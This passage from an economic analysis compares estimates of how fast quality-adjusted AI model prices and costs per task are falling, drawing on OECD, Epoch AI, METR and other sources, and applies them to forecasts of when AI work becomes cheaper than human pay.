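Zhu's main index counts every listing equally, because no public source records how much buyers spend on each model. Archived OpenRouter data include the share of tokens used in 2025 for each of 56 models. With every model counting equally, the hedonic index for this group fell 1.94 a year, and the interval runs from 1.05 to 2.80. Giving each model a weight equal to its share of tokens raises the rate to 3.07, with an interval from 1.70 to 4.06. Buyers on OpenRouter apparently moved toward the models that offered the most for the money.

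This check is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. Even with equal weights, the 56 models give a rate almost four times the main estimate, so they are not typical of the market. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and probably do so more often than companies with contracts. Token shares also give cheap models more weight than spending shares would, because a dollar buys more of their tokens.

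### The OECD's index

*Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) presents a separate index from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. It shows quality-adjusted AI prices falling by about 80% in two years. Zhu dates the fall to March 2023 through January 2025, which works out to 0.88 log points a year. André, Bétin and colleagues also find that cheaper or better models displaced about 30% of the best-value ones every month, so an index that follows the same models over time would quickly stop reflecting what a careful buyer pays.

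Unlike Zhu's index, the OECD index covers image and audio models as well as text models, and it combines them using an assumed pattern of demand. According to the OECD's method note, *AIKoD data*, the quality of a text model is a weighted average of its results on four kinds of test: high-school tasks, graduate-level tasks, novel tasks and people's preferences between answers. The OECD sets those weights itself, while Zhu's come from the statistical fit.

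The note also adjusts the output price of reasoning models, because customers are billed for hidden reasoning tokens. It multiplies the price by the ratio of visible output tokens to all output tokens. That ratio is below 1, so the adjustment lowers the price when it should raise it. If a model writes three hidden tokens for each visible one and its output price is $10 per million tokens, a million visible tokens cost $40, but the formula gives $2.50. Either the note has the ratio upside down, or the index uses it as written and understates the cost of reasoning models.

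OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 update, estimates that quality-adjusted prices for text models fell nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or about 0.72 a year in natural logs. It warns that cheaper tokens may not make AI cheaper to use, because agents consume far more tokens per task.

### The price of a completed task

Zhu tried to measure this by multiplying each model's price by the number of output tokens it uses to get through a fixed set of tests run by Artificial Analysis. The same kind of regression then gives a quality-adjusted price per task. The results do not even agree on the direction:

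| Version of the index | Period | Yearly change in log price | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regression for all months | April 2025 to July 2026 | +0.31 | −0.61 to +1.45 |
| 7-month windows | September 2025 to July 2026 | +0.79 | −0.16 to +1.75 |
| 13-month windows | March to July 2026 | −0.48 | −1.45 to +0.62 |

For the example task, a fall of 0.48 a year would lead to the crossover in four and a half years. With a rise of 0.31 a year, AI's cost would grow faster than pay, so the crossover would never happen.

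The main obstacle is that Artificial Analysis measured token counts only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply the same counts to every earlier month. About two-thirds of the observations combine an old price with a later token count, and the index cannot capture any change in how many tokens a given model uses. The periods are also short. A 13-month window gives no result until it has 13 months of data, which leaves only four monthly changes.

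These results also do not contradict Epoch AI's finding that the cost of reaching a fixed score falls 13-fold a year, because Zhu's task prices cover only 14 of the 87 models that were ever the cheapest way to reach some score in Epoch AI's data. Settling the question would require monthly token counts for the cheapest models as well as the best-known ones.

### The price fall implied by measures of AI output

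The fastest decline comes from a study of output. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate how much AI the United States produces. They report that spending on AI computing grew by 145% in 2024, while quality-adjusted AI output grew by 2,290%. Spending is price times quantity, so the two figures imply a price change:

price at the end ÷ price at the start = growth factor of spending ÷ growth factor of output

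Growth of 145% is a factor of 2.45, and growth of 2,290% is a factor of 23.9, so the price fell to 2.45 / 23.9, or about 10% of its starting level. Korinek and McKelvey assume that companies split computing equally between inference and training, so the same calculation applies to each half.

| 2024 | Spending | Quality-adjusted output | Price fall | Log rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | × 2.45 | × 39.0 | 94% | 2.77 |
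| Training | × 2.45 | × 8.8 | 72% | 1.28 |
| Both | × 2.45 | × 23.9 | 90% | 2.28 |

The figures for 2025 are almost the same because Korinek and McKelvey apply one trend to both years, so their method cannot show whether the fall sped up or slowed down. At the inference rate, the example task would reach its crossover in about ten months.

They estimate spending from data centers' electricity use and chip rental rates, which involves many assumptions. They then calculated inference output by dividing that spending by a price index. Dividing spending by output therefore gives back the same index, so errors in the spending estimate do not affect the 94%.

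Korinek and McKelvey's index counts only benchmark performance as quality. It groups models into tiers by that performance and follows the price per token of the cheapest model in each tier on OpenRouter. This price fell about 97% a year, or 35-fold. Models' answers to benchmark questions also became 2.2 times as long each year, so the cost of an answer fell only 16-fold a year, or 94%. For training, the quality measure is how much computing a developer needs to reach a given level of performance, which falls by about two-thirds a year as algorithms improve.

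Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between benchmarks and economic value is uncertain, and their estimate of "AI GDP" shows how much this matters. AI GDP is the value of AI services and training minus the electricity and labor that go into them. For 2025 it comes to $251 billion in current dollars but $31 trillion at 2023 prices, which is more than the output of the whole US economy. Nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices. Much of what people now do with AI is worth doing only because AI is cheap, so a forecaster can't treat a 16-fold rise in benchmark-quality output per dollar as a 16-fold rise in the paid work that a dollar replaces.

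The table sets the indexes side by side.

| Index | Period | Log rate | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | Jan 2025 – Jul 2026 | 0.07 | 7% |
| Bontadini and colleagues, token price | Mar 2023 – Mar 2026 | 0.28 | 24.5% |
| Zhu, six benchmarks removed | Jan 2025 – Jul 2026 | 0.34 | 29% |
| Bontadini and colleagues, price divided by capability | Mar 2023 – Mar 2026 | 0.49 | 38.5% |
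| Zhu, main version | Jan 2025 – Jul 2026 | 0.51 | 40% |
| OECD, text models | Jan 2024 – Apr 2026 | 0.72 | 51% |
| André and colleagues, all models | Mar 2023 – Jan 2025 | 0.88 | 58% |
| Zhu, scores treated as exact | Jan 2025 – Jul 2026 | 0.89 | 59% |
| Korinek and McKelvey, inference | 2024 and 2025 | 2.77 | 94% |

Korinek and McKelvey's rate is more than three times the next fastest, partly because they follow the cheapest model at each level of performance, while the others mostly average over the market or over well-known releases.

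That cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest models and found much slower declines. The lowest price fell 0.46 a year among models better than the January 2025 median, and 0.84 a year among models better than three-quarters of that month's market. Both rates start in January 2025, after the price war that followed DeepSeek's entry in 2024, so the difference in period may explain some of the gap. The rest must come from the choice of performance level and benchmark.

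## The falling price of a fixed benchmark score

To track costs for an employer whose job must meet a fixed standard, a researcher picks a benchmark and a score, finds the cheapest model that reaches that score at each date, and fits a trend to those prices. This method produces the fastest declines of any price measure.

Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI tracked the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score in a 2025 study, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*. One of their series starts from GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. A model enters the series if it scores at least 33% and costs less than every earlier model that reached that score.

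| Date | Model | Score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

The price of reaching the same benchmark score fell about 300-fold in 21 months. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to the logarithms of the prices, falls 40-fold a year. Comparing only the first and last prices gives 27-fold a year, and fitting the line without Phi 4 gives about 75-fold a year.

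The method also detects slowdowns late. Only a cheaper model adds a point to the series, so if the price stops falling, no new point appears and the fitted rate does not change.

Epoch AI fitted trends to the price of reaching several fixed scores on each of six benchmarks. The price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, most slowly for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo at coding or general knowledge and fastest for matching GPT-4o's 53% on GPQA Diamond.

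The 900-fold figure extrapolates to a full year from four prices over seven months of 2024, when the lowest price fell about 60-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12. It also depends on Phi 4, a small Microsoft model that scored exactly 53% and would not have qualified with one point less. The next models to qualify were DeepSeek-V3 at $0.48 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.18, both within the following eight weeks. Refitting the line with those two in place of Phi 4 gives a fall of about 150-fold a year.

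A one-point difference in score is well within the noise of these tests. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond. Its average for one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 55%, give or take 3 points, while the developer had reported 65%. Epoch AI also warned in the 2025 study that the fastest price falls had all come in the most recent year and might not last.

### Counting the tokens in an answer

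The 2025 study measured the price per million tokens, which leaves out how many tokens a model needs to reach the score. This omission became serious once reasoning models began writing thousands of tokens before each answer.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens at high reasoning effort to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score at low effort with about 5 million. The token count fell almost ninefold but the cost fell only about threefold, so each GPT-5.2 token must have cost around three times as much. A series based on token prices would have kept o4-mini as the cheapest model and shown no fall.

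The error can also go the other way, when a new model has a lower price per token but generates many more tokens. In the same article, Epoch AI acknowledges that its 2025 estimate does not account for reasoning models. It estimates that the cost of a given capability falls "very roughly" 5- to 10-fold a year.

### Pricing a whole benchmark run

Gundlach and colleagues had arrived at the same range by multiplying token counts by token prices. They took the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark from Epoch AI's records. For prices, they took the lowest that any provider charged, from archived pages of Artificial Analysis covering April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted

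ln(cost of running the benchmark) = a + b × ln(s / (1 − s)) + c × t

where s is the score and t is the time in years. The coefficient c is the yearly change in log cost at a given score. This is nearly the same as a hedonic regression, with a straight line in place of the month effects. The larger difference is in the sample. Their main version drops any model that an earlier one had already beaten on both score and cost, which leaves only models that were a best buy at some score.

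The table gives the factor by which the cost fell each year, with 90% intervals for the main version.

| Benchmark | Best-buy models | Best-buy models, open-weight only | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 4.7 (0.7 to 32.2) | no estimate | 1.6 |

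SWE-bench Verified is the closest of the three to paid work, but its estimate is the least certain. That estimate comes from 13 price points, and its interval runs from a rising cost to a 32-fold yearly fall. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that these data are consistent with no progress.

They give three reasons why their rates are so much lower than Epoch AI's in 2025: they count tokens, leave out the first years of the market, and have almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

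They calculated their threefold yearly gain from better algorithms by dividing the figures in the open-weight column by the yearly improvement in hardware. For hardware, they used an older Epoch AI figure, a 30% yearly fall in the price of computation. Epoch AI's newer figure, a 1.49-fold yearly improvement, gives almost the same result, a 3.1-fold gain for both benchmarks.

"Algorithms" here covers everything apart from hardware and the sellers' margins, including better training data and distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one). The threefold figure applies only to the best buys. Across all open-weight models, the cost of a given GPQA score fell 1.2-fold a year, less than the improvement in hardware alone.

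Gundlach and colleagues also grouped the models by GPQA score and fitted a trend to the cheapest models in each group. The cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest-scoring group and 1.7-fold a year in the lowest. A forecaster who quotes a single rate for a fixed score therefore has to say which score it applies to.

### The 13-fold estimate

The 2026 report by Roodman and Luke Emberson covers three years and five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. It measures the average cost per question. For each score and date, they looked for the cheapest way to reach that score across models, reasoning settings and token limits.

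The reasoning settings matter because they can change a model's score and price. A buyer who needs 27% on FrontierMath has no reason to run GPT-5.2 on high effort if low effort reaches that score. A price series that recorded only each model's best score would miss the cheaper option.

The cost of a given benchmark score fell 13-fold a year on average, or 47% a quarter, but the rate varied by type of benchmark. According to Roodman and Bye, the cost fell 39% to 43% a quarter on games (7- to 10-fold a year) and 50% to 52% on mathematics (16- to 19-fold). Coarser evidence suggests that costs have fallen at a similar pace since November 2021, when OpenAI made GPT-3 generally available.

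Roodman and Bye call the numbers "reasonably representative of reality" but not exact. The spread between benchmarks gives a rough idea of how far off they may be. In the example task, where AI starts out costing ten times as much as a person and pay rises 3% a year, AI's cost falls to the person's after nine months at the fastest of these rates and after 14 months at the slowest.

Their best-known example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series reached it for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004. The test has 198 questions, so the cost of a full run fell from about $59 to 8 cents. This 725-fold fall works out to more than 80-fold a year, about six times the average factor, so prices usually fall much more slowly than in this example.

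The price of reaching a given benchmark score falls fastest when the score is new, by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology push the price down.

In Epoch AI's 2025 study, the price of matching GPT-3's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from $60 per million tokens in November 2021 to $2 in March 2023, or 14-fold a year. It fell from $0.20 in December 2023 to $0.07 in October 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year.

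The right rate for a crossover forecast therefore depends on how long ago a model first reached the level the job requires. If a model first reached it this month at ten times the person's cost, and the price decline slows steadily from the early pace to the later one, the crossover comes after about seven months. If models reached that level two years ago and the AI still costs ten times as much as the person, the crossover takes about a year and a half, so the 13-fold average fits neither job well.

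### The best model costs more every year

Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, sums up the 2026 report as AI getting "smarter and cheaper". AI has become cheaper for a buyer who sticks to one benchmark score, but costs have risen for a buyer who always uses the best model available. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even though the price per token generally fell.

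The price of a fixed score can fall while the cost of a record score rises, because the last few points take far more computation. In Gundlach and colleagues' illustration, the price of inference falls 10-fold, but a score one percentage point higher takes 100 times as much inference, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

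Spending of this kind accounts for much of the apparent progress on some benchmarks. Among the best-buy models, scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast once Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of a run constant. Holding it constant made much less difference on AIME and SWE-bench Verified. The 3- to 18-fold range is rough, because only five to seven models on each benchmark set a record.

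For a wage forecast, this means a new ability tends to start at a high price and then get cheaper quickly. In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI's 2026 article, an AI first becomes able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model at a cost of $50,000. If costs fall 10-fold a year, the job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. A person who charges $5,000 for it is cheaper than the AI for one year.

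Rising launch costs lengthen that period. If next year's new abilities start out three to 18 times as expensive, relative to pay, as this year's did, the crossover comes three to eight months later, assuming costs fall at the early pace. The delay is longer if the decline has slowed by then.

### Why hedonic indexes fall more slowly

Zhu's hedonic index fell 40% a year, while the cost of a fixed score fell 92%. A small hypothetical market can produce a gap this large. In this example, capability is a test score, and the first three models have the same prices in the second year as in the first.

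| Model | Capability | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $1 | $1 |
| B | 2 | $4 | $4 |
| C | 3 | $16 | $16 |
| D | 3 | not on sale | $1 |

A buyer who needs a capability of 3 pays 94% less in the second year, and one who needs a capability of 2 pays 75% less. A buyer who needs only a capability of 1 saves nothing. The time-dummy regression, fitted to all seven prices, yields a price fall of 44%. It gives models B and C as much weight as D, although D does everything they do at a lower price.

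Gundlach and colleagues ran the same regression on both kinds of sample, so their results show how much this matters in practice.

| Estimate | What it prices | Models | Log rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, main version | a token | all with a capability score | 0.51 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, GPQA Diamond | a benchmark run | all | 1.33 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, GPQA Diamond | a benchmark run | best buys | 1.67 |
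| Gundlach and colleagues, AIME | a benchmark run | all | 1.94 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, AIME | a benchmark run | best buys | 2.46 |
| Roodman and Emberson | a question | cheapest at each score | 2.56 |

Restricting the sample to the best buys adds 0.3 to 0.5 to the log rate, which explains a modest part of the gap of about two. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that other models improve more slowly on these benchmarks because their developers have different goals, such as speed or other abilities.

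A larger part, 0.8 to 1.4, separates Zhu's index from Gundlach and colleagues' regressions on all models. Three differences contribute to it, but the published figures do not show exactly how much each one contributes.

One difference is whether the price is measured per token or per question. When a newer model needs fewer tokens for the same score, as GPT-5.2 did, the saving lowers the cost per question but not the price per token. The choice of unit could also narrow the gap, because models that reason at length use more tokens per question.

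The studies also cover different periods. Gundlach and colleagues' data start in April 2024 and Roodman and Emberson's in 2023, so both include price cuts from before January 2025, when Zhu's main index begins. Zhu's index also includes the first half of 2026, when it did not fall.

The choice of benchmark and score also affects the measured rate. Zhu averages over dozens of tests and every level of capability, while a fixed-score study follows particular scores on a few tests. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of the lowest GPQA scores fell 1.7-fold a year, a log rate of 0.53, which is almost the same as Zhu's 0.51. The price of the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, a log rate of 3.4. So a single benchmark can produce roughly the hedonic rate or one well above Roodman and Emberson's, depending on the score.

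For a job with a fixed standard, the fixed-score series is the better guide if the benchmark score is a fair stand-in for doing the job.

### Leaked questions and hand-picked scores

Contamination, the leakage of benchmark questions into training data, can exaggerate the fall in a fixed-score series too. Epoch AI's 2026 article describes its 2025 figures as probably "unusually vulnerable" to contamination. It adds that distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle in general, and many of the cheapest models are distilled. Zhu's audit also flagged GPQA Diamond, the source of the 725-fold example.

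The effect is probably not large enough to remove the trend. Suppose leaks inflate the scores of today's cheapest models so much that a model with the ability those scores suggest costs ten times as much. Correcting for that over three years would lower the yearly fall in price from 13-fold to about 6-fold. In the example task, the crossover would move from 11 months to about 15. An error of the same size would distort a short series much more, which is another reason to distrust the 900-fold figure.

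Saturation causes a different problem. Once nearly every model reaches a score, the series tracks the price of the smallest models on the market, which has little room to fall. This may partly explain why prices fall more slowly as a score ages.

Choosing scores after seeing which models did well could also exaggerate the price decline. Epoch AI's 2025 thresholds were the scores of well-known models such as GPT-4o, many of which were expensive when they came out, so those price series start near a peak. Gundlach and colleagues' main regression avoids this problem by using every score at once, and it still shows prices falling about 5- to 12-fold a year.

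Researchers who chose other benchmarks found that prices fell faster. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses two coding benchmarks. The halving time in its title is equivalent to a fall of about 64-fold a year. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy CatalystNeuro, and MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* both use data from Artificial Analysis, but the first gives about 30-fold a year and the second about 73-fold. These estimates are less thorough than Roodman and Emberson's report, and the gap between the last two shows how much the result depends on the analyst's choices, even with the same data source.

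In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr suggested that prices had fallen partly because AI companies sell at a loss. Open-weight models provide a partial test, since few of the companies that host them would subsidize them for long. On GPQA Diamond, their cost at a given score fell 4.6-fold a year, close to the 5.3-fold for all best-buy models, so subsidies and shrinking margins can explain little of the fall. On AIME, the cost fell 4.7-fold a year for open-weight models and 11.7-fold for all best-buy models, so subsidies and shrinking margins could explain much more of the fall.

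### Old scores and real jobs

The hardest objection to answer is that many of these scores are worth nothing to an employer. GPQA Diamond offers four choices per question, so guessing gets 25%. GPT-4 scored 33%, which is only slightly better. Employers don't pay for science answers that are wrong two times in three, so a 40-fold yearly fall in the price of that score doesn't directly affect any wage.

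Gundlach and colleagues defend the method by arguing that buyers who care about cost will usually choose the cheapest model that reaches a given level of performance. This holds for work where the required quality stays the same. A company that sorts incoming invoices will need the same accuracy next year, so it gains from every price cut at that level. The argument holds less well where employers compete on quality. A law firm whose rivals use the best model may have to use it too, and its costs then follow the rising trend.

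For settled work, the forecaster still has to find the score that matches the standard, and no published study of fixed scores shows which score that is. A practical substitute is to test several models on a sample of the job and find the release date of the earliest one that is good enough. That model's age indicates which part of Roodman and Bye's range of price declines to use, from 75-fold a year for a new ability to 4.7-fold a year for one that is two years old.

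Long jobs may also have a price floor that does not show up in question-and-answer benchmarks. Epoch AI's 2026 article suggests that models below some size probably cannot work well as general agents, however developers train them. If so, the cost of agent work will fall more slowly once the cheapest capable models reach that size, and further savings will have to come from hardware and from faster software to run the models.

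## The cost of a finished task against a person's pay

The price of a fixed score leaves out what an employer pays to check whether a result is good. The cost per completed task includes that expense and the cost of failed attempts. R in the crossover formula is the cost per completed task divided by what a person costs on the same job.

### Expected cost per success

If each attempt costs C and succeeds with probability p, then

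expected cost per success = C ÷ p

Erol, El and colleagues (2025) used this formula in *Cost-of-Pass* to compare AI models with human experts. They ran ten models released between May 2024 and January 2025 on six benchmarks, with eight attempts at each question. For each question, they divided the average cost of an attempt by the share of attempts that succeeded. They then estimated what an expert would charge, using typical pay and answering times. For example, a GPQA Diamond question takes an expert about 35 minutes, which comes to $58 at $100 an hour.

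If a model never gets a question right, its cost per success is infinite and the buyer has to pay the expert. For each question, Erol and colleagues therefore took the lower of the model's cost per success and the expert's cost, then averaged the results over the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Expert alone | Best model, with the expert as fallback | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | $58 | $8.07 | o1 |
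| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | $20 | $2.03 | o3-mini |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | $12 | $0.21 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | $3.50 | $0.11 | o3-mini |
| BBQ (questions that test for social bias) | $0.10 | $0.006 | GPT-4o |
| Two-digit addition | $0.02 | $0.00005 | Llama-3.1-8B |

On the harder benchmarks, most of the remaining cost is the expert's pay. OpenAI's o3-mini got 72% of its attempts at GPQA Diamond right, at about a cent per attempt, so dividing the average cost by the average success rate gives one or two cents per success. With the expert as fallback, the average cost per question was $8.18. That is almost exactly what it costs to pay an expert $58 each for 18 of the 128 questions, which implies that o3-mini got about 18 questions wrong on all eight attempts. More attempts would have helped little on those questions. A cost per success calculated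 from benchmark averages can therefore be hundreds of times too low.

For the same reason, the result depends heavily on wages. When Erol and colleagues replaced American pay with Indian pay, the cost with o3-mini fell from $8.18 to $4.13, although the model's price stayed the same.

They also tracked the cost as new models came out. It halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500 and every 7.1 months on AIME, which are log rates of about 3.2 and 1.2 a year. These rates apply only to the part of the cost above a floor, because the fitted curve levels off at a constant. Extrapolating the halving times to the whole cost would predict costs far below that floor. On the science and arithmetic benchmarks, the cost dropped sharply with the first models and then hardly moved.

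Four of the six benchmarks had at least one question that no model answered correctly, so the buyer still needed an expert. School mathematics was one of the four, though a single question with a wrong answer key would be enough to place it in that group.

The study's closest match to paid work is a simulated customer service desk for an airline and a shop. A human agent on $20.59 an hour spends about six minutes on a request, which costs $2.06. With GPT-4o available in May 2024, the average cost per request was $1.22. By the end of January 2025 it had fallen to $0.73, a log rate of decline of about 0.7 a year. That rate is rough because the test had only 16 tasks, but it is well below the 2.56 that Roodman and Emberson found for a fixed benchmark score.

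Erol and colleagues left out the cost of checking answers, and one of their experiments shows why that matters. They told a small model to answer multiple-choice questions at random. On GPQA Diamond, its cost per success was $0.0002, against $8.07 for the best real model. But its answers would be useless to an employer unless someone worked out which quarter of them were right. A cheap substitute for checking is to ask a model the same question several times and keep the most common answer, but this did not lower the cost on any of the six benchmarks.

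### Checking, retrying and handing over to a person

If every attempt also costs K to check, retrying until one succeeds costs

(C + K) ÷ p

An employer can also try the AI once and give the failures to a person who costs H, which comes to

C + K + (1 − p) × H

Suppose a task takes a person two hours at $60 an hour, so the human cost, H, is $120. An AI attempt costs $5, succeeds half the time and takes $15 of someone's time to check. Retrying until the AI succeeds costs $20 ÷ 0.5, or $40, on average. Making one attempt and having a person do the task if it fails costs $20 plus half of $120, or $80, on average.

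Suppose the AI's price falls 13-fold in a year, as the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score does. An attempt then costs 38 cents, but the cost of retrying falls only from $40 to about $31, and the cost with a fallback from $80 to about $75. The cost of retrying falls at a log rate of 0.26, a tenth of the rate for the AI's price. Even if the AI were free, retrying would cost $30, because a success still takes two checks on average. Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% at the old price would cut the cost to $25, which saves more than making the AI free.

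The $40 estimate depends on attempts being independent, so that a second attempt at a failed task has the same 50% chance of success as the first. If the AI instead always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the other half, the average success rate is still 50%, but every retry fails.

| AI attempts before a person takes over | Independent attempts | Same half always fails |
|---|---|---|
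| 1 | $80 | $80 |
| 2 | $60 | $90 |
| 3 | $50 | $100 |
| 5 | $42.50 | $120 |

After five attempts in the right-hand column, the employer has saved nothing compared with hiring the person at the start.

Real agents fall somewhere between the two columns. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested 17 models on 21 programming tasks for Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites, with three runs per task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of its 63 runs but failed one task all three times. If failures were independent, the chance of any of the 21 tasks failing all three runs would have been about 1%. An employer should therefore stop retrying sooner than the formula suggests.

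In the same test, the cost of checking can change which model is cheaper. The 63 runs cost $75 with Fable 5.1, or $1.29 per success. They cost $3.31 with GLM 5.3 Flash, which succeeded 52 times, or 6 cents per success. But Fable 5.1 needs fewer checks per success, so it becomes the cheaper of the two once a check costs more than about $10, which is ten minutes of work for the person in the example.

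The $40 figure also holds only if the checker catches every failure. If the checker lets one failure in ten through, the employer retries less often and the cost per accepted result drops to about $36, so AI looks cheaper at first. But one accepted result in eleven is bad, and if each of those costs $500 to fix later, the true average is about $82.

### The dispute over hourly costs

The best-known measure of how much work an agent can do is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long people take, that an agent completes half the time. METR tests agents on software tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to the success rate and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. According to METR's figures from November 2026, reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra have a horizon of about a working week, and horizons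 double roughly every 3.6 months.

The horizon does not include cost. Even if an agent's cost per hour of human work stays constant, tasks at the horizon get more expensive because they get longer. With a doubling every 3.6 months, they are ten times as long after a year, so both the agent and the person would cost ten times as much per task. The important question for a crossover forecast is whether agents are getting more expensive per hour of human work they replace.

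In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord concluded that they probably are. He used a METR chart of the horizon that several models reached under different limits on spending per task, and divided the spending limit by the horizon to get an hourly cost. For example, a model that needs a $10 limit to reach a two-hour horizon has an hourly cost of $5.

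As the spending limit rises, the horizon at first lengthens more than proportionally, so the hourly cost falls. The hourly cost is lowest at what Ord calls the sweet spot, then rises as the horizon levels off. Ord also marks a saturation point, where 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. METR's reported horizons are closer to this point than to the sweet spot, because METR spends freely to find the best a model can do.

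At their sweet spots, the models cost from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with about $120 for a human engineer. Costs were much higher near the full horizon, where Grok 4 cost $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour ones, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord infers that higher spending explains part of the growth in horizons, and that practical use of agents will increasingly lag METR's trend.

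Ord calls this moderate evidence and lists its weaknesses. The chart covers few models, and Ord did not fit a trend against release date. The prices for OpenAI's reasoning models were estimates based on o1, an expensive older model, so the true costs of o3 and GPT-5 could be several times lower. This is a serious problem because those two models account for much of the apparent rise.

A critic then recalculated the costs from METR's records of individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. For each model, the critic took completed tasks about as long as the model's horizon, multiplied the tokens used by their price, and divided by the cost of a person doing the same task. The median ratio for current frontier models was about 3%. The ratio showed no upward trend, even though horizons had grown from minutes to hours.

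The critic also calculated an affordable horizon, the longest task that a model has at least a 50% chance of completing with its cost capped at a set share of the person's cost. The calculation multiplies two fitted curves, one for the chance of success and one for the chance that a successful run stays under the cap. Since 2024, horizons have doubled about every three months with no cap, and every 3.0 to 3.3 months with caps between a quarter and 1/32 of the person's cost. If spending had driven the progress, tight caps should have slowed this growth.

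The two results differ mainly because a spending limit is the most a run may cost, and most runs cost less. The limit needed to reach a given horizon also depends on tasks much longer than the horizon, because METR fits its curve to tasks of all lengths. Suppose an agent costs $2 for every hour of human work it replaces, whatever the length of the task. Its horizon is two hours, partly because it completes a few eight-hour tasks at $16 each. A limit of $4 would turn those successes into failures and lower the horizon below two hours. Reaching the two-hour horizon takes a limit of $16, which works out to $8 an hour, four times the true cost.

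In METR's data the gap was larger. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but it needed a spending limit above $10 to reach a horizon in that range. Across models, dividing the limit by the horizon overstated the median hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64. The error varies so much between models that it could create a false trend or hide a real one.

The critic's objection is sound, and hourly costs worked out from spending limits should not go into a crossover forecast. But 3% is too low for an employer's cost ratio because it counts only successful runs. At a 50% success rate, an employer pays for an average of one failed run for each success. If failed runs cost the same as successful ones, the ratio rises to 6%. If they cost ten times as much, because the agent keeps going until it hits its limit, it rises to 33%. When the critic includes failed runs, the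 medians rise for o1-preview, o1 and o3 and change little for most other models, but a median barely reflects the few very expensive runs that an employer also has to pay for.

Successful runs may also be the easy ones. An agent that completes a few eight-hour tasks probably completes those that need little computing, and the rest could cost far more. The critic acknowledges this and relies on the trend rather than the level. This selection affects every model, so it is less likely to distort the trend, but it could if it became stronger as horizons grew.

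Both sides had to estimate prices. METR's records give the total number of tokens in a run without separating input from output, so the critic multiplied the total by the simple average of the input and output prices. This probably overstates the cost of coding agents, which mostly reread their own long records and are charged the lower input price for doing so. The critic checked the method against a few runs with known costs and found it reasonable.

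The effect on a forecast depends on how fast prices fall. Ord's highest figure is $350 an hour for o3. If each attempt spends all of it and half of the attempts fail, a successful hour of work costs $700, or 5.8 times the engineer's $120. If pay rises 3% a year and AI prices fall 13-fold a year, the rate for a fixed benchmark score, AI would match the engineer's cost after about eight months. If prices instead fall 40% a year, Zhu's quality-adjusted rate, it would take more than three years.

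By the critic's figure, the crossover has already happened, and checking the work costs more than the AI. At 3% of the $120 hourly rate, the computing for an hour of the engineer's work costs $3.60, while a ten-minute check by the same engineer costs $20.

Neither calculation includes the cost of checking the work, because METR's tasks come with automatic tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do much worse when METR judges their work as a whole instead of running tests on it. A lower success rate raises the cost per success, so the cost ratio is higher for usable software than for code that passes tests.

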